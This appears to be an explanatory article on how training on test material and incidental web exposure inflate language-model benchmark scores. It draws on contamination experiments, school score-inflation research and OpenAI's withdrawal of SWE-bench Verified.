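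A test's format can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until pretraining reached about 10²² operations, and then improved quickly. Researchers call such a jump "emergence". When the models were trained on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, their scores began to improve at about a twentieth of that computation. The smaller models had probably already learned some of the answers but couldn't give them in the form the test required.

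The same adjustment changes conclusions about developers and about the pace of progress. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat Meta's Llama 2 models and the Pythia research models, which did no better than chance. After it, all three families improved with computation in much the same way. On MMLU, the adjustment also cut the apparent progress since November 2023 in the best score available for a given amount of computation to about a sixth. The newest models in the study date from June 2024, so a current model's lead could have quite different causes.

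### Giving every model the same practice

Hardt, who co-wrote the study, has long argued that a benchmark's rankings are more useful than its scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one image dataset to another, even a similar one, while the order of the models usually does. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

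Unequal task training can distort rankings as well as scores, because a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it. He proposes letting every model train for the test. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the remedy on a larger scale. They ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's own training data. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order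 of about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, had been the least typical benchmark. Its average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks had also been fairly low, with a τ of 0.55, and rose to 0.84. At the lower level, a buyer who picked a model by its score on one mathematics benchmark could easily have made a poor choice for the other.

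Zhang and colleagues have evidence that fine-tuning does not impose an order of its own on the models, which could make the new rankings agree better without making them right. They measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia pages and other texts from 2025, which were too recent for any of the models to have trained on. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, but instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

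The method requires a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 fine-tuned models and trained each at three learning rates to find the best. In the earlier study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 400 for running the tests. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks, because a ranking on one would carry over to the others.

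Some of the method's limits are harder to remove by spending more money. The method needs practice questions, which many newer benchmarks no longer provide, and some commercial providers make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion weights. They also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the average may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

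Equal practice doesn't correct for test-item training either, because a model that has memorised the answers keeps them while its competitors practise on other questions. The result also measures a model's potential, meaning how good it could become with preparation. That is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but the ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use a chatbot as it comes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

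### What schools learned about test preparation

Hardt compares models to students who have prepared unequally for an exam, and education researchers have studied such preparation for decades. One of them, Daniel Koretz, studies score inflation, in which scores rise more than pupils' learning does. In Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, he writes that 25 years of research show that inflation is common and often very large.

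*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies forms of test preparation by whether the score gains they produce are likely to be meaningful. According to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, the forms that researchers have documented include outright cheating, coaching that produces misleadingly high scores, and reallocation, which means moving teaching time towards subjects that count, or within a subject towards the parts that the test stresses.

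The clearest case of cheating is drilling on the test's own items. ASCD's *Teaching to the Test* gives the example of a district whose pupils should learn 500 words and whose test samples 25 of them. If a teacher copies the test and drills those 25 words, a pupil's score no longer indicates how many of the 500 the pupil knows. The article condemns drilling on "clones" of the items for the same reason. For a language model, the equivalents are training on the test items and, for very close clones, training on semantic duplicates.

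The newer models seem to have received something much like coaching in the test's format for MMLU. Choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores is closer to reallocation, which is harder to judge because the pupils do learn what the teacher emphasises. Suppose that half of the 500 words are nouns and the test always uses nouns. A teacher who notices this and teaches only the nouns can get a pupil who knows 250 words to score 100%, without anyone seeing the test in advance and without teaching any word that wasn't on the list.

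Koretz uses the same reasoning against the claim that a test cannot mislead if it matches the curriculum. In Education Week (2008) he argues that scores become inflated if the test is somewhat predictable in content, format, style or scoring, and teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores. Some of the most serious known cases come from a Kentucky testing programme built on the state's own standards. AI benchmarks are more predictable than most school exams, since many are fixed sets of questions that anyone can download.

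To detect inflation, researchers compare the gains with those on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that has no consequences for the school. If pupils have learned more mathematics, their scores should improve on the audit test too. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared Texas's high-stakes test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*. On the national test, the mathematics scores of Texas fourth-graders had improved significantly more than those of pupils elsewhere, but less than their own scores on the state test. So some of the progress was real, and the state test exaggerated it. But two tests never cover exactly the same content, so a modest difference could arise without any inflation.

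A related benchmark can serve as an audit test for a language model, as the controls did in the experiments on shallow generalization. But the audit works only while developers don't care how their models score on it, and they soon want to do well on a benchmark that exposes weak models. This may have happened to Willison's pelican test once it became famous.

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, recommends a more permanent separation, with one assessment system for measuring pupils and another for judging their teachers. The reason is that the features that make a test consistent from year to year also make coaching worthwhile. A developer could likewise use public benchmarks to guide its work while someone else reports on the finished model using a test the developer has never used.

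The comparison with schools is imperfect because a school year has a fixed number of hours, so more time on nouns means less on verbs. A developer can often add task data without removing anything else, so the model may lose little or nothing in other areas. That makes task training less harmful than shifting lesson time in a school, but the benchmark score will still overstate the model's ability in areas that got no extra training.

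### The claim behind the score

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend task training by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the Games in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers let everyone train this way rather than banning it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The researchers expect that nobody will be able to detect, forbid or discourage task training in general, so they argue that evaluators should give every model the same preparation.

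Defenders can add that practice for a good test is useful practice. The Wilson Quarterly's *Teach to the Test?* argues that teachers are supposed to teach the skills a test covers, and that the harm comes from excessive drill in the format and from neglecting untested subjects. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the test. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", since developers know much better how to raise scores than how to make meaningful benchmarks.

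Critics object to what people conclude from the scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that the popularity of benchmarks has encouraged people to pursue record scores and has left the benchmarks vulnerable to overfitting and gaming. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) hold that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability, and that claims based on influential benchmarks go far beyond what those benchmarks were designed to test. On this view, a score would support less than people think even if nobody had trained for the test, and task training increases the difference.

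The Olympic story also leaves out the critics' worry about how well a benchmark score predicts performance on other questions and other work. The score matters mainly as evidence of that performance, whereas a runner who wins in Mexico City gets the medal regardless of how fast they would run at sea level. Letting everyone train at altitude makes the race fair, but it does not make the result a better guide to performance elsewhere.

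In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that one side is defending one use of a benchmark score while the other is attacking a different use. A developer uses a benchmark as a compass, to check whether a change is an improvement. A regulator or a hospital would need a certificate, a score high enough to justify trust in the system. A compass can be useful even if its scores are inaccurate, as long as it ranks models correctly. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Koyejo calls task training "not cheating" but says it can still distort the ranking if developers do different amounts of it.

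Much depends on how the score is used. The imaginary developer C openly commissioned 10,000 questions in the style of a test and raised its model's score from 70 to 78 by training on them. If C says that the model will answer about 78% of new questions in that style correctly, the score supports the claim. If C says that the model is better than a rival that scored 74 without special practice, a buyer should want to see the rival's score after the same practice. If C says that the model reasons better in general, the score is weak evidence, and results on tests that C did not train for would be much stronger. A hospital that wants to rely on the model for a particular job needs evidence from that job.

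C's training is the same in each case, and it is not cheating. But C would mislead people if it made the second or third claim without mentioning the 10,000 questions. Reporting how many test items appear in C's training data would not correct the false impression, because the number is zero.

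## How much can a test question met by chance in web text raise a score?

Researchers have planted test questions in pretraining data to measure how incidental exposure affects a score. The gain on the planted questions ranged from undetectable to more than 50 percentage points. It depended mainly on the number of copies, when in training they appeared, the size of the model and how much other text it trained on.

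### From a benchmark to a training corpus

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted it as present if at least 80% of the strings occurred in the text. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022, they found 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions and 32.6% of a sample from the harder part of ARC. They found only 0.2% of a sample from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, in the same collection, but 5.5% in a single crawl from January 2025.

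Some benchmarks consist of material that was already public, such as problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, or from Codeforces, whose website publishes competitors' solutions once a contest ends. In other cases, people copied questions from an existing benchmark. Xu and colleagues traced GSM8K questions to benchmarks or quizzes built from them, and questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, to blogs and papers that print one as an example. A benchmark's own files can also end up in training data. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, carry a marker string so that developers can find and exclude them, but *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) points out that this did not keep BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data.

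A search of web text can miss test items that enter training data with code. In the January 2025 crawl, Xu and colleagues found one of the 500 items they checked from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. But they searched only for the bug descriptions, not the fixes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the tasks in the benchmark's most widely used version come from twelve popular Python projects, and that half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. AI developers train models on such public repositories, and anyone can download datasets of GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

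Translated test questions are even harder to find. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four models on Arabic versions of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two detection methods that examine only English text mostly missed the exposure. The experiment shows that exposure in one language can raise scores in another, but it doesn't show how much a translated page in a web crawl would raise them, because the researchers fine-tuned finished models.

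### Questions with and without their answers

A page that contains only the question helps a model much less than one that also contains the answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the matches they found. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the matching items appeared with the answer in the benchmark's format, and 10.9% appeared without any answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%.

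In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 325 billion tokens and planted sentences from a 2023 translation test in the data. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. When the data contained each sentence together with its translation, the larger model gained up to 30 points and the smaller one up to about 9. The original sentences alone, or the translations alone, produced small and inconsistent gains, and extra copies of them made little difference.

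The planted pairs were also good practice material, so some of the gain could have been real improvement in translation. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues used a 2024 test that they had not planted. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the planted test than on the 2024 test, so at least in the most heavily exposed models, most of the gain on the planted test did not come from better translation.

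The researchers also put the sentence and its translation in separate places. This raised the score more than the translation alone did, but less than the complete pair did. A question on one web page and its answer on another may therefore still help a model. But the model needs some background to benefit from either. For Yoruba and Wolof, which the researchers had not deliberately included in the training data, scores stayed near zero even with a hundred copies of the complete pairs.

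The effect is harder to see when researchers have not planted the test in the training data themselves. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models do not always score higher on the benchmark questions that appear in web data. The questions that people copy onto the web may be harder or easier than the rest, which can hide an effect or make one appear where there is none.

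### Copies, model size and forgetting

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) chose at random which benchmark questions to plant in a model's training data. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, removed near-duplicates and divided the rest into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and planted each question in the other groups 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on the group. The model's score on the group they kept out shows roughly how it would have done on the planted questions without exposure.

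The amount of training text matters as much as the number of copies. A common rule, named after the model Chinchilla, recommends about 20 training tokens for each model weight. Models trained by this rule answered the following percentages of test questions correctly.

| Weights in the model | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
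| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Bordt and colleagues infer from a 774-million-parameter model that a single copy of each test question in the training data could raise the score by as much as 3 points. One copy of all 10,000 held-out questions would have made up only 0.003% of that model's training text.

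Larger models gain more from the same exposure. With the training text fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. Training on more text reduces this gain. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the amount of text recommended by the Chinchilla rule, but had no detectable effect at fifteen times the recommended amount. Many developers now train on far more text than the rule recommends. OLMo-7B, for example, trained on 17.5 times the recommended amount.

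The effect shrinks because models forget. In one run, Bordt and colleagues planted all the copies early in training and then continued with new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of it, even 144 copies no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy. When they kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting before the effect had disappeared, so the text has to be new for the effect to disappear completely. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone.

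One mechanism behind this is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every training step. The direct contribution of an update made at step *t*₁ has shrunk by step *t*₂ to the fraction

*w* = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γₙλ)

where γ₁ to γₙ are the learning rates at the *n* steps in between and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps leave about 5% of the contribution. By this measure, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. An old example can still have an indirect influence, because it changed the model on which all later updates built. In their experiments, however, forgetting was faster than the formula alone implies.

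Models may not always forget test questions completely. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and still found a significant effect of 144 copies after the same amount of further training. It also found a significant effect for the smallest number of copies but not for the numbers in between, which it attributes to differences between the groups of questions rather than to exposure. Those differences could also have affected the result for 144 copies.

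Larger models behave similarly. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each planted item. With the smaller amount of text, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks, and the effect was weaker with the larger amount. By the end of training, the models had no measurable memory of items that had appeared only in the first quarter. They remembered items better when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Bordt and Kocyigit found the strongest effect when copies were spread evenly, so the findings differ on late exposure, but in both studies early exposure faded most. Developers normally shuffle their web data, which spreads the copies out, so an experiment that plants items only in one early burst understates the effect of meeting them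 in a web crawl.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) exposed models to five copies of a test set and found that their scores rose sharply, then fell back to those of a clean model, one that had not seen the test. Post-training could then reopen the gap between the exposed and clean models. Testing a model right after pretraining may therefore underestimate how much exposure will raise the final model's score.

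The gain on a whole test equals the gain on the exposed questions multiplied by the share of questions exposed. If 28% of a benchmark were in the training data, as for MMLU in DCLM-baseline, a gain of 15 points on those questions would raise the total score by about 4 points, and a gain of 3 points would raise it by less than 1. Gains of this size could change the order of closely matched models but not turn a poor model into a very good one. The 15- and 3-point gains come from models with fewer than a billion weights. Today's largest models memorise more easily but also train on far more text, and no experiment described here used a model with more than 8 billion weights.

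### Reciting a whole solution

A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but writing out a solution requires a much stronger memory because the model must keep to the solution for hundreds of tokens. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied this with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set.

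With up to about 10 copies of the benchmark in their training text, the models scored hardly better than those with none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, far more than one benchmark would normally take up in a web crawl.

The models had learned very little mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero at every level of exposure they report. In the Hubble experiments, planting some multiple-choice questions likewise gave little or no help with others from the same benchmark. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues improved performance on unseen murder mysteries by fine-tuning on worked solutions.

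A single copy still left a trace, although it did not improve the models' answers. Almost all the models exposed to one copy predicted the text of the reference solutions better than the researchers estimated they could have after any amount of training on the clean data.

The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, scores fell by a factor of about two after light exposure and by a factor of up to 40 after heavy exposure, because one wrong token can keep the model from reciting the rest of a solution correctly. Longer solutions were also harder to recite.

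These tiny models could solve almost no MATH problems on their own. A current model that can already solve most of a problem may need only a hint, which a faint memory might provide. The threshold of 100 copies is therefore a poor guide to how much exposure such a model would need.

### Popularity and publication dates

Most outsiders cannot plant questions in a commercial model's training data, but they can check its scores for signs of web exposure. If exposure raises scores, the model should do better on questions that appear online more often and worse on those published after its training data ends.

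In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. Roberts and colleagues followed this up with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before September 2021, when the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo nominally ended, and 1,378 from after it. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories, and adjusted for its difficulty rating.

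For the older problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of this count was associated with a 4.5% increase in GPT-4's odds of passing a test case. For the newer problems, the estimate was 0%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to +1.4%. This difference is fairly good evidence that the older problems, or their solutions, were in the training data. If popular problems were easier in some way that the ratings don't measure, we would expect the newer ones to show the same relationship.

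The evidence from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles, is weaker than it looks. The increase was 47.8% for GPT-4 on older puzzles, but neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer ones, so it is impossible to tell from those whether popularity on GitHub would have helped. Recall also didn't follow the expected pattern. Neither model was better at reproducing the titles of problems that were common on GitHub, and both were worse at reproducing the topic labels.

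Scores do not always drop on questions published after a model's training cutoff. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), recent cybersecurity benchmarks have shown only limited effects of the cutoff date. When scores do drop, either deliberate training or incidental exposure could explain it, since a developer cannot train on questions that do not yet exist. The link between scores and a problem's popularity on GitHub is stronger evidence of exposure through web data, because a developer who trained on a complete copy of the test would have no reason to favour popular problems.

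### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recent case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and exposure during training as the reasons.

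The faulty tests helped to reveal the exposure. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In some, the tests require a particular function name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Skill alone should rarely be enough for such tasks, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

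One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its tests expect a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that this parameter had "maybe" been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. This is unusually direct evidence that remembered text can affect a result, because the model used what it remembered to meet a requirement it could hardly have guessed. But OpenAI says the model was remembering Django's release notes, so a programmer who knew the later version well could have supplied the same name without having heard of SWE-bench.

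To see how widespread exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, original fix and tests, and let it change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific information each reply added to what was in the prompt. The strongest cases were checked again for signs that GPT-5 had given the answer away. OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training.

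The three published examples differ in strength. Gemini was given only a task's ID, yet it produced the corrected rule for valid usernames, along with the file and line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given the ID and a phrase from a bug report saying that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. That phrase suggests half of the fix, but the model's output also included the other half, a check for a missing password. Claude reproduced several lines of code and the comment above them word for word. The fix deleted those lines, which were in the project's public code beforehand, so a model could reproduce them without having seen the fix.

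### What a task's ID gives away

A model could learn to recite a fix from a task ID such as django__django-11099 by training on GitHub pages, even if its data contained no file from SWE-bench. The ID contains the project's name and the number of a public pull request, which the model could connect with the fix. Another of OpenAI's examples, sympy__sympy-18199, comes from a pull request that fixed three issues, numbered 17373, 17377 and 18212, so the number in the ID belongs to the pull request.

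The recitation is still evidence of contamination, because the public fix is the test's reference answer, but it does not show that anyone collected the fix to train the model for the test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) warns more generally that signs of recall alone do not show how the information became available.

Comparing SWE-bench with other projects helps to separate knowledge of the benchmark from knowledge of GitHub. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for outside repositories. The 53% shows how often models can succeed through general knowledge and sensible guessing. The higher figure for SWE-bench suggests some extra familiarity with its tasks, although its projects are also unusually famous.

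### How many points exposure added

OpenAI's audit gives no estimate of how much exposure raised any model's score. If exposure explained all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score on the 500-task test. But some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, and exposure may also have helped with tasks that were not faulty. OpenAI says models that had seen the problems are more likely to succeed, but does not compare them with an unexposed model. It also does not report how many tasks the three models could recite, or whether they learned them in pretraining or later.

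Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an outside estimate of a related effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell the most, though they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure. The renaming generally caused most of the loss.

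The renaming test measures familiarity with a whole project, which a model can have without having seen the fix for a particular bug. It may also overstate the effect of that familiarity. In one example, Django's QuerySet, which represents a set of database queries, is renamed LedgerSuite, which would make the code harder to follow even for a programmer who had never used Django.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise made tasks harder in general by trying it on 110 tasks newer than the model they were testing, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder, but if the score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

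Developers can exclude tasks with known exposure from a benchmark score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the release notes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged problems from the headline scores. Such a screen can miss some exposure, because having seen a task can help a model even when it does not recite the task recognisably.

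### The replacement test

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models, it had found some exposure there too, but much less often, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of the quality of the tasks. An automated review supervised by researchers classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers in a separate review put the number at 249. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

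These figures imply that models passed broken tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so at least 14 points of the best model's 80.3% must come from broken tasks. With the lower count of 200, the minimum is about 8 points. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but by either count there are too few of these to account for all those points. The model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. It may have memorized the original fixes, as GPT-5.2 had memorized `edit_only`, or inferred what the tests required from the surrounding code. The later audit did not investigate which.

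## What changes when a developer trains on the exact test questions after pretraining?

Test questions make up a far larger share of post-training data than of a web crawl. They also usually appear in much the same form as in the test, and the model gets little later training that could make it forget them. How much the score rises depends on the training method and on what the model learned in pretraining.

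### The same questions in a smaller dataset

GPQA-Diamond, a demanding selection from the GPQA science test, has 198 questions. If each question and its answer take up 300 tokens, the whole test is 59,400 tokens long. One copy would make up about 4 parts in a billion of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus, but 0.06% of a 100-million-token fine-tuning set, a share 150,000 times larger.

Some fine-tuning sets are bigger than that. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, report that OLMo 2's has 939,000 examples and about 1.3 billion tokens. The same test would make up 0.005% of those tokens. But OLMo 2's final stage, reinforcement learning, used only 29,900 examples, so adding 198 test questions would increase that number by about 0.7%.

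In a single pass over either dataset, the training program uses each test question once, so making the questions' share of the data 150,000 times larger does not mean their effect grows by the same factor. The score also depends on the size of the training steps, the number of passes and how many of the questions the model was getting wrong.

### Repetition, format and timing

The three kinds of training treat a test question differently in other ways too.

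| | Pretraining on web text | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | As many copies as the crawl collected | Often several passes over the data | Many attempts at each question, often over several passes |
| Format | Whatever the web page used | Usually a chat prompt and response | Usually a chat prompt |
| Tokens trained on | All, including the question | Usually only the supplied response | Only the model's own attempts |
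| Timing | Any point in the longest stage | Late | Usually last |
| Reward for a correct answer | None | None | Correct attempts become more likely |

The format matters because developers usually introduce the chat template, a set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, only in post-training. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with only the opening of its template. On average, the text it generated resembled its fine-tuning data more closely than text it generated from an empty prompt. The model had evidently learned to associate the template with that data. Since people normally test chat models through the same template, the model may produce an answer learned in post-training more easily than one learned from a forum page.

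A model can learn the answer to a question in fine-tuning without learning to recite the question, because developers usually exclude the question's tokens from the training loss. Reinforcement learning excludes them too, yet Barbero and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the model Open-Reasoner-Zero repeated some of its reinforcement-learning questions word for word. Many of its training questions became more probable during that stage, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers do not know why. The model may simply have become more likely to write questions in that style.

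### Copying an answer or rewarding one

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, set out the objectives of the different stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a response *r* to a question *q*, and training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σₜ log p(*rₜ* | *q*, *r₁* … *rₜ₋₁*)

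Here *rₜ* is the response's token at position *t*, and p is the probability the model gives that token, given the question and the earlier part of the response. Making L smaller teaches the model to copy the supplied response, even if that response contains a mistake or is one the model would never have found itself. Pretraining uses the same sum, but over every token in a document.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response *o*, and training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

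J = E[R(*q*, *o*)] − β · D

R is the reward, for example 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over the model's attempts. D measures how far the model has moved from its state before this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the formula for how strongly each attempt counts:

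Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4, so the update strongly favours the rare success. If four are correct, each gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) notes that two related methods also train the model only on groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

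If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this falls to about 8% of groups, and at 0.01% to about one group in 1,250. Supervised fine-tuning could teach the model the answer in all three cases, so it would be the better choice for a developer who wanted to cram answers that the model cannot find. Reinforcement learning is better suited to making a model reliable on questions it sometimes gets right.

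Many models have plenty of questions that they answer correctly on some tries but not reliably. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo 2 model through reinforcement learning and tested it on GSM8K. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but before this training it had already solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. Some of those successes may have been lucky, since wrong reasoning can still end in the right number.

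Over a whole training run, reinforcement learning can strengthen answers the model already finds and also help it solve problems it previously failed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Practice on other problems can help the model start solving a hard one, and training can then reward those successes.

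The evidence on the other side has also weakened. It includes cases in which the original model overtook its trained version when both had many attempts at each problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared nine publicly available trained models with their originals on identical problems. Only one pair met the statistical test for such a reversal, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for running several tests.

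Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model more than copying. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With one worked solution per problem, supervised fine-tuning improved reasoning in other subjects less than reinforcement learning did. The difference disappeared when they fine-tuned the model on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, many of them with wrong final answers. A benchmark's answer key normally provides only one solution per question, so fine-tuning on it is closer to the version that generalised worse.

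### Reinforcement learning on the test itself

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on test questions alone, without their answers. The model attempted each question 64 times, and the program treated the most common answer as correct. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

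This training used the test questions but not their answers, so recall of the answer key cannot explain the gains. Repeating the MATH-500 training with the real answers produced almost the same score curve. Training on one benchmark also improved the model's results on the others. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from getting the model to give good answers more consistently.
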